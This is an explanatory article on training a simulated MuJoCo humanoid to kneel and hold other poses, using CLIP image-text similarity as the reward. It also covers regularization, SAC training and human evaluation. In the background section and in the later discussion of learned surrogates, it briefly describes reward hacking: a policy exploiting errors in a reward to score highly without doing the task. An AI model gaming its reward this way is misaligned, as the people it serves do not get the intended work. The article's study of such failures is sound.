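# Teaching a simulated humanoid poses with CLIP rewards, and how far the result depends on encoder size

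## Background: a reward made from a sentence and a picture

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Somebody has to supply the rule that computes the reward. For a board game, the rule can be as short as one point for a win and nothing otherwise. Most of what a person might want from a robot has no such short rule. Researchers then either write a long formula by hand, which is often infeasible, or collect many human judgements and train a second model to predict them, which is expensive.

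In October 2023, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues published *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, in which they trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, sit in the lotus position and do the splits. They described each task in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The only reward was a score from CLIP for how well each rendered picture of the humanoid matched the sentence. CLIP is a publicly available vision-language model (VLM), a type of model trained on images and text together that can relate one to the other.

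### The humanoid as a learning problem

The humanoid is simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move under gravity, contact and force. The researchers used a ready-made MuJoCo environment, Humanoid-v4. According to Gymnasium's documentation page, *Humanoid*, the body has a torso, two arms and two legs, and it moves only through torques (turning forces) at 17 hinges: three at the abdomen, three at each hip, one at each knee, two at each shoulder and one at each elbow.

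In reinforcement learning terms, the humanoid's *state* is its full physical situation at one moment. Humanoid-v4 represents it as 376 numbers, including the height and orientation of the torso, the angle of every joint, the velocities, and the contact forces on each body part. An *action* is a list of 17 numbers, one torque per hinge. By default, the simulator accepts a new action every 0.015 seconds of simulated time and computes the next state. The *policy* is the learned rule, here a neural network, that the agent (the program controlling the body) uses to choose an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to a stopping point. By default, the body starts upright with a little random disturbance, and the run stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso leaves a set range of heights.

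Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. If every step spent in a pose earns a reward, the best policy gets into the pose quickly and stays there, without a separate instruction to hold it.

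The setup has no built-in knowledge of how people move. The joints limit what the body can do, but the network starts from random values, and early episodes consist mostly of twitching and falling over. A person told to kneel can already balance and has knelt before, whereas the policy must learn everything about the task from the reward.

### Why kneeling is hard to write down

Humanoid-v4 does come with a reward of its own, for walking. It consists of a fixed bonus for each step on which the torso stays at a healthy height, plus a term for forward speed, minus penalties for large torques and hard impacts. A sister environment rewards standing up. As Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup* sets out, the body there begins on the floor and the reward at each step is

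$$\frac{z}{\Delta t} + 1 - \text{torque penalty} - \text{impact penalty}$$

where $z$ is the height of the torso and $\Delta t$ a fixed sliver of time. One number out of the 376 does nearly all the work. (Rocamonde and colleagues describe standing up, with a reward for height, as the standard task of Humanoid-v4 itself. The documentation disagrees, though nothing in their experiment hangs on it, because the CLIP score replaces the built-in reward.)

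Kneeling has no number of this kind. A reward that is highest when the torso is at kneeling height is just as high for a squat or a body halfway through a fall. If the designer adds a term for knees on the floor, a figure on all fours still collects part of the reward. Adding terms for an upright back, the shins and the feet leaves half a dozen terms to weigh against one another. If a weight is badly chosen, the learning algorithm may settle on a contortion that scores well but looks nothing like kneeling. Exploiting errors in the reward to score highly without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

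An engineer could probably write a correct reward formula for kneeling with enough work, but would have to start over for the lotus position and again for the splits. Anyone can tell from a single picture whether a figure is kneeling, which is why a reward that works from pictures is desirable.

### How CLIP scores a sentence against a picture

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in January 2021. It consists of two neural networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Both embeddings have the same length, so we can treat a picture and a sentence as vectors in the same space and measure the angle between them.

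The training data for the original models were 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, gives the exercise as follows: for a given image, pick out the text that really belonged to it from among 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. In practice the training procedure takes a batch of pairs, embeds all the images and all the texts, and compares every image with every text. It then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs point in closer directions and the mismatched ones point further apart. For the pair numbered $k$, with image embedding $i_k$ and text embedding $t_k$, both scaled to length 1, the quantity to be made small is

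$$-\log \frac{e^{\,i_k \cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_n e^{\,i_k \cdot t_n/\tau}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{\,i_k \cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_n e^{\,i_n \cdot t_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how heavily near misses count. The first term shrinks when the image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions. The second shrinks when the caption lies closer to its own image than to the other images.

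*Cosine similarity* measures how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

This example uses invented embeddings with three entries each; real ones have hundreds or more. A picture of the humanoid on its knees has the embedding (2, 1, 2). The caption "a humanoid robot kneeling" has (1, 2, 2), and "a humanoid robot standing up" has (2, 2, −1). Drawn as arrows, all three embeddings have length 3.

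- Picture and "kneeling": (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.
- Picture and "standing up": (2×2 + 1×2 − 2×1) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

The first caption matches the picture best, so CLIP classifies it as kneeling. OpenAI illustrates the same comparison with the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP needs no training on labelled pictures of dogs and cats first. *Zero-shot* means using the pretrained model this way, with no further training on the task or the environment.

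A reward instead compares one fixed sentence with pictures that change as the body moves. Suppose the humanoid stands up and its picture has the embedding (3, 4, 0), with length 5. Its similarity to "kneeling" is 11/15, or about 0.73. The kneeling frame earned 0.89, so training will favour the torques that led to the kneeling frame. A score of 0.73 is fairly high for a figure that is not kneeling at all, but this does no harm by itself because learning depends on the difference in score between frames. If that difference vanishes, or random variation between pictures swamps it, the reward gives the humanoid nothing to learn from.

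There is some reason to expect a usable gap even for a sentence that has never been used as a task. The text encoder accepts any string, and the second term of the training objective rewards picking the right image for a given caption. Many images on the internet show kneeling people and many show robots, though perhaps none has the caption "a humanoid robot kneeling". The hope is that the embedding of the combined phrase will still be close to the embeddings of images that match it.

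Scoring a humanoid's poses still differs from the task CLIP was trained on, though. In training, the wrong images for a caption were sampled at random and usually showed something else entirely, whereas successive frames of an episode show the same figure on the same floor with its limbs in slightly different places. Some of the weaknesses OpenAI lists could also matter here. CLIP did little better than chance at counting objects or judging how far away the nearest car was. It had trouble with fine distinctions such as variants of aircraft, and its answers could change with the wording. It also did poorly on pictures unlike those in its training data, and a computer-drawn humanoid is not much like an ordinary photograph. On a standard set of handwritten digits, CLIP reached 88% accuracy, against 99.75% for people.

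### Earlier CLIP rewards and the 2023 study

Two groups had already tried CLIP as a source of robot rewards in 2022, and both ran into trouble with sentences. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, worked with recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. They gave CLIP a goal, such as an open microwave, ranked the recorded frames by similarity to it, and checked how many of the top 25 really showed the goal. The form of the goal made an enormous difference, as these averages over six tasks show:

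| Form of the goal | Correct among the top 25 frames |
|---|---|
| Picture from the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Picture from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawing | 41.9% |
| Sentence | 9.8% |
| Random choice of frames | 11.4% |

Sentences did slightly worse than picking frames blindly. One door-opening task reached 46% with a sentence, and none of the other five tasks got above 8%. Cui and colleagues then trained policies from the recordings, using the similarity as the reward and internet pictures as goals. The policies reached about 91% of an expert's return, compared with 81% for plain imitation of the same recordings. A CLIP score could evidently serve as a reward, at least when someone supplied a picture of the finished task.

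Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, specified the goal with text alone. Their simplest version was very close to the later humanoid reward. It embedded the goal text and the camera image, then multiplied the two embeddings. With unmodified CLIP, this trained a double inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem with two linked rods, slightly better than a reward computed from the true physical state. It failed on all three manipulation tasks they tried, which were pushing one puck close to another, stacking a block, and placing a block to the right of another. They attributed this to CLIP's inability to distinguish spatial relationships. To fix it, they automatically generated captions for random images of the scene ("on the left of", "on top of" and so on) and fine-tuned CLIP (trained it further) on them. The fine-tuned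 reward did as well on the three tasks as one that used the objects' true positions.

Rocamonde and colleagues distinguish their work from both of these because it uses only the pretrained model and a sentence, with no goal picture or fine-tuning. The earlier pendulum experiment had already done this, but their 2023 work applied it to a harder problem, a body with 17 powered hinges and a set of poses for which no ready-made reward existed.

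The lead author, Juan Rocamonde, was at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. Ethan Perez of Anthropic proposed the project, and David Lindner of ETH Zurich led it. The other co-authors were Victoriano Montesinos and Elvis Nava. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The team was partly interested in supervision. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the work, presents it as a toy model of schemes in which one pretrained model oversees the training of another, which researchers had mostly studied with text alone.

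Rocamonde and colleagues report that the humanoid learned five of the eight poses they tried, each from a single sentence. They also report that encoder size had a strong effect. On kneeling, the one pose for which they compared encoders, only the largest of four CLIP models gave a policy that worked. They attribute most of the failures to the limits of the CLIP models of the day, so they expect later VLMs to serve as rewards for a wider range of tasks.

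## From a sentence to a trained policy: the procedure step by step

Rocamonde and colleagues used an unmodified CLIP model and a standard learning algorithm. To connect the two, they chose how the simulator draws the scene, how to word the goal, how to turn embeddings into a reward, and when to compute that reward in a run of ten million steps.

### Drawing the scene

Rocamonde and colleagues gave the humanoid and background in Humanoid-v4 more realistic colours. They also replaced the default camera, which moves with the body, with a fixed one pointing at the humanoid and tilted slightly down. They explain that the moving camera could make some poses impossible to evaluate.

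Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel in three versions of the scene to see how much each change mattered. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the humanoid knelt for at least half the steps.

| Colours and textures | Camera | Success rate on kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Modified | Original | 91% |
| Modified | Modified | 100% |

The new colours accounted for 55 of the 64 points of improvement, and the new camera added the other nine. There is no result for the new camera with the old colours, so the camera might have helped more without the colour change.

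The scene's textures matter a lot. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP rewards work better the more "photorealistic" the scene is, because such images are closer to the encoder's training data.

They arrived at this idea through a much simpler problem called MountainCar, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Only the car's horizontal position really matters there, so they could plot the CLIP reward against it. With the standard line drawing, the reward was highest in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was badly shaped and gave a learner little to follow. They then added textures to the mountain and the car to make the picture look more like the goal prompt, "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". With the textures and the regularization explained below, the reward rose with the height of the hill. Policies trained on the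 textured version succeeded every time for most regularization strengths, while no policy trained on the plain version succeeded.

The conjecture is probably incomplete. In CartPole, another simple problem in the same study, the program has to balance a pole on a moving cart. The standard picture is about as schematic as MountainCar's, yet the CLIP reward peaked at the upright position with no added textures and no regularization. Perhaps a vertical pole is easy to recognise in any style. Recolouring the humanoid may also have both made the picture more lifelike and made the limbs easier to tell from the floor, and the kneeling experiment can't separate these effects. It does show that changing the picture can change the outcome even when the sentence, the encoder and the algorithm stay the same.

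Outside robotics, *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) gives a similar diagnosis. The researchers trained a language model to write code for drawings and tried CLIP scores as part of the reward for matching a text. The scores gave only weak supervision, which the researchers attributed to the drawings being built from rectangles, spirals and curves, far from the natural images in CLIP's training data. They got a much stronger signal by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM that answers questions about pictures in words, whether each drawing fitted the prompt. Abstract pictures are evidently a problem for CLIP but not for every VLM.

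A single image from a fixed camera hides whatever is behind the body and leaves distances ambiguous. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, used a modified version of the same humanoid, placed cameras in front, to the left and to the right, and averaged the similarity scores across views. They show examples of poses that look acceptable from one side but are badly wrong from another, and averaging avoids choosing these. Each extra camera adds another image to render and encode. Rocamonde and colleagues used one view, which was enough for kneeling.

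### Wording the goal

Each pose has one goal prompt:

| Pose | Goal prompt |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" |
| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" |
| Splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" |
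| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" |

Rocamonde and colleagues say these were the first prompts they tried for each task, with no prompt engineering (rewording a prompt until the model responds better). Elsewhere in the paper, they say that additional prompt engineering brought no major improvement on the three poses that failed. Both statements can be true if the table lists first attempts and the rewording came afterwards, but the paper does not list the alternative prompts. The claim is strong for the five poses that worked, since nobody had to search for a phrase that happened to work.

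"Meditating" and "practicing gymnastics" don't specify joint angles, but such words often accompany photographs of people in those positions, so they may still move the text embedding closer to the embeddings of the right images. Five of the eight prompts contain "standing up". An upright humanoid with its arms hanging down already matches much of the prompt about crossed arms, so any extra reward for crossing them has to come from the rest of the prompt.

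### The CLIP reward

Write $l$ for the goal prompt, $x$ for the humanoid's physical state, and $\psi(x)$ for the picture that the simulator renders of that state. The reward is the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding, $\text{CLIP}_L(l)$, and the picture's, $\text{CLIP}_I(\psi(x))$:

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(x))}{\|\text{CLIP}_L(l)\| \; \|\text{CLIP}_I(\psi(x))\|}$$

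The program encodes the sentence once, at the start. After that, computing each reward requires rendering one picture, passing it once through the image encoder and doing a short multiplication.

The reward is computed from a single frame, so a humanoid that passes through a kneeling shape while falling gets as much reward in that frame as one that has settled there, and gets less only in the frames that follow. Tasks that consist of movement, such as waving or walking, would need a different method, and Rocamonde and colleagues mention video encoders as one possible extension.

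Later researchers have used the formula mainly for comparison. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes it as a baseline, with a frozen CLIP encoder, a prompt encoded once and the cosine similarity used directly as the reward. *Preference VLM* (2025) gives the same equation and describes it as often too coarse for fine-grained tasks such as handling objects. It plots the reward along an expert's run, where the reward should ideally rise steadily as the expert nears completion, but the curve followed that progress only partly. A coarse reward is less of a problem for poses than for manipulation tasks, since the humanoid can learn from a reward that only scores the finished pose above the alternatives it tries.

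### Goal-baseline regularization

Even for a pose, an image's embedding reflects the colour of the floor, the shadows and how large the figure appears, as well as the position of the limbs. Changes in these other features can raise or lower the cosine similarity while the pose stays the same. Cachet and colleagues call rewards from VLMs highly oscillatory and blame this for slow and unreliable learning.

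Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional remedy. It uses a baseline prompt alongside the goal prompt, a neutral sentence that describes the scene without the goal. The baseline is "a humanoid robot" for all eight poses. The change from the baseline embedding to the goal embedding should capture what the pose, such as kneeling, adds to the baseline description, so the method discounts any part of the image's embedding that lies off the line between the two.

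Scale all three embeddings to length 1 and call them $\mathbf{g}$ (goal prompt), $\mathbf{b}$ (baseline prompt) and $\mathbf{s}$ (current frame). Let $L$ be the straight line through the tips of $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and let $\mathbf{p}$ be the point on $L$ closest to $\mathbf{s}$. The regularized reward is

$$R_{\text{reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathbf{p} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

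where the strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. In words, the method slides the frame's embedding some of the way towards the line and then measures how far it still is from the goal.

At $\alpha = 0$ nothing slides. All the vectors have length 1, so

$$R_{\text{reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

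which is the plain CLIP reward again.

At $\alpha = 1$ only the point $\mathbf{p}$ counts. Every point on the line has the form $\mathbf{b} + t(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b})$, with $t = 0$ at the baseline and $t = 1$ at the goal. Write $c$ for $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{b}$ and $d$ for the difference $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{b}$. The closest point to $\mathbf{s}$ then has

$$t = \frac{(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b})}{\|\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}\|^2} = \frac{d + 1 - c}{2(1-c)}$$

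and its distance from the goal is $|1-t|$ times the length of $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}$. Putting this into the reward gives

$$R_{\text{reg}} = 1 - \frac{(1-c-d)^2}{4(1-c)}$$

The two sentences fix $c$ throughout training, so the frame affects the reward only through $d$. This term measures how much better the frame fits "a humanoid robot kneeling" than "a humanoid robot". The reward rises with $d$ as long as $d < 1-c$.

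Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{b} = 0.9$, since the two sentences are nearly the same. A kneeling frame has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal prompt and 0.27 to the baseline prompt. A standing frame has 0.28 to both. In a second kneeling frame, a slight shadow lowers both similarities by 0.03, to 0.27 and 0.24.

| Frame | $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ | $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{b}$ | Reward at $\alpha = 0$ | Reward at $\alpha = 1$ |
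|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.98775 |
| Kneeling, with shadow | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.98775 |
| Standing | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.975 |

Regularization improves the reward even though it shrinks the gap between clean kneeling and standing from 0.02 to 0.01275. At $\alpha = 0$, the shadow lowers the score by 0.03, which is more than kneeling adds, so a shadowed kneeling frame scores below a standing one. At $\alpha = 1$, the shadow does not affect the score, and both kneeling frames score above the standing one.

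The smaller gap does no harm by itself. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to each reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which policy is best. A gap of 0.01275 with nothing disturbing it is therefore easier to learn from than a gap of 0.02 buried under swings of 0.03. (Scale does have some effect in practice, because the learning algorithm weighs the reward against a bonus for random behaviour.)

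Intermediate strengths fall between the two cases in a simple way. The offset from $\mathbf{s}$ to $\mathbf{p}$ is at right angles to the line, so Pythagoras's theorem splits the squared distance in two:

$$R_{\text{reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{g}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2\,\|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{p}\|^2$$

The last term contains everything off the line, and increasing $\alpha$ shrinks it. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 leaves 64% of the term, 0.4 leaves 36% and 0.6 leaves 16%. In the invented example, the shadowed kneeling frame still scores slightly lower than the standing frame at 0.2. At 0.4 it scores higher, about 0.729 to 0.725.

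Two short sentences give little detail about a pose, and Rocamonde and colleagues note that the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant. Full strength ($\alpha = 1$) removes whatever that direction misses. The method also can't correct for a disturbance that changes $d$. If a shadow makes the figure look less like a kneeling robot but no less like a robot, the reward still falls.

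### What the regularization achieved

Rocamonde and colleagues compared the rewards for kneeling with human labels of which frames showed the pose. They used the EPIC distance, which measures how far two reward functions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. Regularization lowered the distance for encoders of all four sizes, and more for the small ones. Most regularization strengths between 0 and 1 did better than either extreme, and the exact value made little difference.

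The trained humanoids showed no such gain. The researchers tried strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the three poses that had failed without regularization. At 0.2 the humanoid did about as well as before, and at the higher values it did worse. They suggest that regularization may be more useful for small encoders than for the large one they used here, or that the improvement in the reward may be too small to affect behaviour. Human evaluation was too expensive for them to test which explanation was right. Regularization itself may also have hurt training. If crossing the arms moves an image's embedding mostly in directions off the line, strong regularization would remove the signal the humanoid needed.

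The kneeling task also could not show whether regularization helps, because the unregularized reward already gave a 100% success rate with the largest encoder. The most informative test would have been to train kneeling policies from a small encoder with and without regularization, since that is where the EPIC distance improved most, but the paper reports no such comparison. The main humanoid results all use $\alpha = 0$, so the baseline prompt played no part in the five successes. The evidence for regularization comes from the EPIC distances and from MountainCar, where it helped turn a badly shaped reward into a usable one.

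### The training loop

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as torques. They used the implementation in the stable-baselines3 software library and changed only the source of the reward.

SAC trains two kinds of neural network together. The *actor* is the policy: it takes in a state and gives a probability distribution over actions, from which the program draws the torques. The *critic* estimates how much return will follow if the humanoid takes a certain action in a certain state. For a recorded step from state $x$ to state $x'$ with reward $r$, the critic should have predicted roughly

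$$r + \gamma\,\big[\,Q(x', a') - \eta \log \pi(a' \mid x')\,\big]$$

Here $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy in the new state, $Q$ is the critic's estimate for that action, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The logarithm term is a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\eta$, that keeps the policy from settling too early on a behaviour that earns some reward. Each update moves the critic's prediction towards this target, then shifts the actor towards actions with high $Q$.

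The reward appears in only one place in this expression, so a CLIP score can replace a hand-written formula without any change to the rest. SAC also learns from a *replay buffer*, a large store of past steps, and it makes no difference if an older version of the policy took those steps. That allows a step to wait for its reward, which suits an image encoder that works fastest on many pictures at a time. The full loop runs as follows:

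1. The text encoder turns the goal prompt into an embedding, once.
2. The current policy controls the humanoid. The program stores each step as a state, an action and the state that followed, in a waiting list with no reward attached.
3. When the list holds 3,200 steps, the program renders the states as pictures and passes them through the image encoder together.
4. It computes the cosine similarity of each picture with the goal prompt, applies goal-baseline regularization if wanted, and moves the step with its reward into the replay buffer.
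5. SAC draws past steps from the buffer and updates its networks. Then the humanoid goes on moving with the updated policy.

In the published pseudocode, the program uses images only to compute the reward. The recorded steps that SAC learns from contain physical states. This makes the problem much easier than learning from the camera image alone, because the policy doesn't have to work out from pixels where the humanoid's knees are.

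### Settings and cost

All the humanoid runs shared one set of values:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of training | 10 million steps |
| Length of an episode | 100 steps |
| Steps collected before the first update | 50,000 |
| SAC updates | 100 for every 100 steps |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.95 |
| Learning rate (how far each update moves the networks) | 0.0006 |
| Pictures per CLIP batch | 3,200 |
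| Saved copies of the policy | one every 128,000 steps |

Ten million steps amount to 100,000 episodes and 3,125 batches for CLIP. If the simulator ran at its default of 0.015 seconds per action, each episode lasted 1.5 seconds in simulated time, and the whole training run lasted about 42 hours in simulated time.

Rocamonde and colleagues chose these values in preliminary experiments on kneeling and then used them for every pose. This gave kneeling a small advantage, and they also tested the textures, the regularization and the encoders on that pose. The same values worked for the lotus position and the splits, which suggests the method does not depend on careful tuning. They tried further tuning for the three poses that failed, without major improvement.

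Episodes have a fixed length so that the program cannot earn more reward just by lasting longer. CartPole normally ends an episode when the pole drops. The researchers removed that rule because, if every step earns some positive reward, the program would otherwise learn to balance the pole even from meaningless scores. Humanoid-v4 has a comparable rule by default, which ends an episode when the torso goes outside a set height range. The paper does not mention switching this rule off, but the researchers presumably did, since a humanoid would otherwise end the episode by sitting down.

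With a discount of 0.95, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for about 36% of an immediate one, and a reward 60 steps ahead for under 5%. Viewers of the videos noticed that the humanoid often fell over after reaching its pose, and one asked whether it was rewarded only for getting there. Lindner and colleagues replied that the reward comes at every step and that falling lowers it, as plots of the CLIP reward over an episode show. A policy that stayed in position would have scored higher, so they attribute the falls to the learning algorithm, which didn't find one. The discount may have contributed, since a fall late in the episode barely changes the discounted return from the first moves. Starting with short episodes and lengthening them during training made the humanoid fall less, but Lindner and colleagues left this out of the final experiments because they wanted to show that off-the-shelf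 algorithms were enough.

Computing the reward used most of the hardware. Rocamonde and colleagues ran the physics on CPUs and the SAC updates on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, but they spread the rendering and the CLIP encoder over four of these GPUs, each handling 800 images per batch. According to their contribution statement, Montesinos was responsible for the parallel rendering and training that made larger CLIP models usable. Without this work, they might not have tested the only encoder with which the humanoid learned to kneel.

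Later work has tried to avoid running the encoder during training. Cachet and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict the image embedding directly from the positions of the body parts, without rendering. This computed rewards up to 40,000 times faster, and the network was accurate enough that adjusting a pose to raise its predicted score also raised its true score. *MVR* (2026) also fitted a learned function to CLIP's output when it reimplemented the humanoid method for comparison. These shortcuts reduce the computation needed for training, but they add a second approximation to CLIP's own, and a policy can exploit errors in either.

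In the 2023 experiments, CLIP computed the rewards used both to train the policy and to choose which version to evaluate. Each run saved about 78 copies of the policy, and the researchers always evaluated the one with the highest training reward. A person judged the pose only after that choice.

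## Judging whether a pose has been learned

Nobody has a formula for whether a humanoid is kneeling, so Rocamonde and colleagues could not check the trained humanoid against a correct reward and relied on human judgement in two ways. To get a success rate, a person watched videos of the finished policy and noted how long the humanoid held the pose. To get an EPIC distance, a person labelled still frames as showing the pose or not, and the researchers calculated how well the CLIP reward agreed with those labels. An EPIC distance needs no new training run, so comparing many versions of the reward this way takes much less compute.

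### Success rates

The rater worked from a written condition for each pose:

| Pose | What counts as holding it |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees touch the floor; the humanoid is not losing its balance or kneeling in the air |
| Lotus position | Seated, with both knees on the floor and facing outwards, and the feet facing inwards |
| Standing up | Standing without falling |
| Arms raised | Standing with both arms raised |
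| Splits | On the floor in the side splits, with the legs stretched out |
| Hands on hips | Standing with both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest |
| Arms crossed | Standing with the arms crossed; hands that merely touch do not count |
| Standing on one leg | Standing in balance with only one leg touching the floor |

The conditions are not equally strict. In a real lotus position each foot rests on the opposite thigh, but here an ordinary cross-legged seat would probably pass. The "arms raised" condition has no minimum height. The remarks about hands on the chest and kneeling in the air seem to have been written to rule out near misses that someone had already seen. That would make the ratings more consistent, but it would also mean the researchers settled the conditions after seeing some of the results.

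For each pose, the rater watched 100 episodes of 100 steps each and sorted them into five groups, according to whether the humanoid held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least 50 steps.

This cut-off discards most of what the rater recorded. Here is how it treats four invented policies:

| Behaviour | Average steps in the pose | Success rate |
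|---|---|---|
| Holds the pose for 25 steps in every episode | 25 | 0% |
| Holds it for 75 steps in every episode | 75 | 100% |
| Holds it for 100 steps in half the episodes and never in the rest | 50 | 50% |
| Holds it for 50 steps in every episode | 50 | 100%, or 0% under a stricter reading |

The policy that holds the pose for 75 steps holds it three times as long as the one that manages 25, but their success rates are 100% and 0%. A policy can therefore score 0% even if the humanoid got into the pose. It can also score 100% when the humanoid doesn't stay there, since one that kneels by step 20 and topples over at step 75 counts as a success.

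The last row of the table has two answers because the paper gives the rule in two ways. The main text says at least 50% of the steps, but the caption to the histograms of raw labels says the researchers counted values "above 50 steps". With only five groups, the choice of rule decides whether all the episodes labelled 50 count as successes. If the rater rounded to the nearest label, that group would contain everything from about 38 to 62 steps. This could matter for a pose with a middling score, such as hands on hips.

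Some allowance for time is reasonable because the humanoid has to get into a pose before it can hold it. The allowance matters more for some poses than others. The humanoid starts upright by default, so it is almost in position for standing when the episode begins, but for the lotus position it first has to get down to the floor and fold its legs.

### One rater, and the best of four runs

Victoriano Montesinos, a co-author, was the only rater. The paper doesn't mention hiding from him which pose or encoder a video came from. This probably mattered little when the humanoid was plainly sitting on the floor, but more when he had to decide whether its hands were on its hips or slightly above them. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol very basic and possibly biased, and published videos so that readers could judge for themselves.

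The choice of policy is a bigger problem for judging how reliable the method is. Rocamonde and colleagues trained four times for each pose, using a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) each time. Of the roughly 312 copies of the policy saved across those four runs, they evaluated only the one with the highest CLIP reward.

The choice of run didn't depend on the ratings, and anybody using the method could make it in the same way, so this isn't cherry-picking in the usual sense. A score of 100% is good evidence that the method can produce a policy that works, but weak evidence about how often a run does so. If only one run in four learns a pose, and selecting by CLIP reward always finds a successful run when there is one, the best of four will succeed about 68% of the time. If half of all runs learn the pose, it will succeed about 94% of the time.

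Rating 100 episodes doesn't help with this, because they all come from the same policy. The ratings give a good estimate of that policy's success rate, since a policy with a true rate of 97% would succeed in all 100 episodes only about one time in twenty. But they don't measure how the other three runs performed. Choosing a run by CLIP reward can also make a method look worse than it is. If the humanoid learned to cross its arms in one run but found a contorted pose that CLIP scored higher in another, the rater would have seen only the contorted pose.

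*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a study of rewards for training robot-control models, reports the spread between training runs. It evaluates three training seeds separately, over 2,000 episodes each, and gives the average success rate with its standard deviation.

### Why compare rewards directly

Watching a trained policy can mislead people about the quality of its reward, even with perfect raters and plenty of seeds. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good reward looks bad if the learning algorithm fails to find the behaviour that earns it, and that a bad reward can look good because a policy only reveals which behaviour scored highest. For example, a user might prefer state A to B and B to C, while the reward ranks them A, C, B. The reward seems fine as long as the agent can reach A, but if the way to A is blocked,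 the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. A CLIP reward could likewise score kneeling highest but prefer a humanoid lying on its face to one crouching with its knees just off the floor. Watching a humanoid that had learned to kneel would not reveal this error.

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to measure the difference between two rewards without training a policy. It first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best. One such difference is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ to the reward for moving from state $x$ to state $x'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a long episode these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state that no policy can influence. To remove them, EPIC replaces each reward $R$ with a standard form:

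$$C(R)(x,a,x') = R(x,a,x') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(x',A,X') - R(x,A,X') - \gamma R(X,A,X')\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions.

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps. The correlation is 1 when the rewards rise and fall together in a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 when they have no such relationship and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. The distance is

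$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

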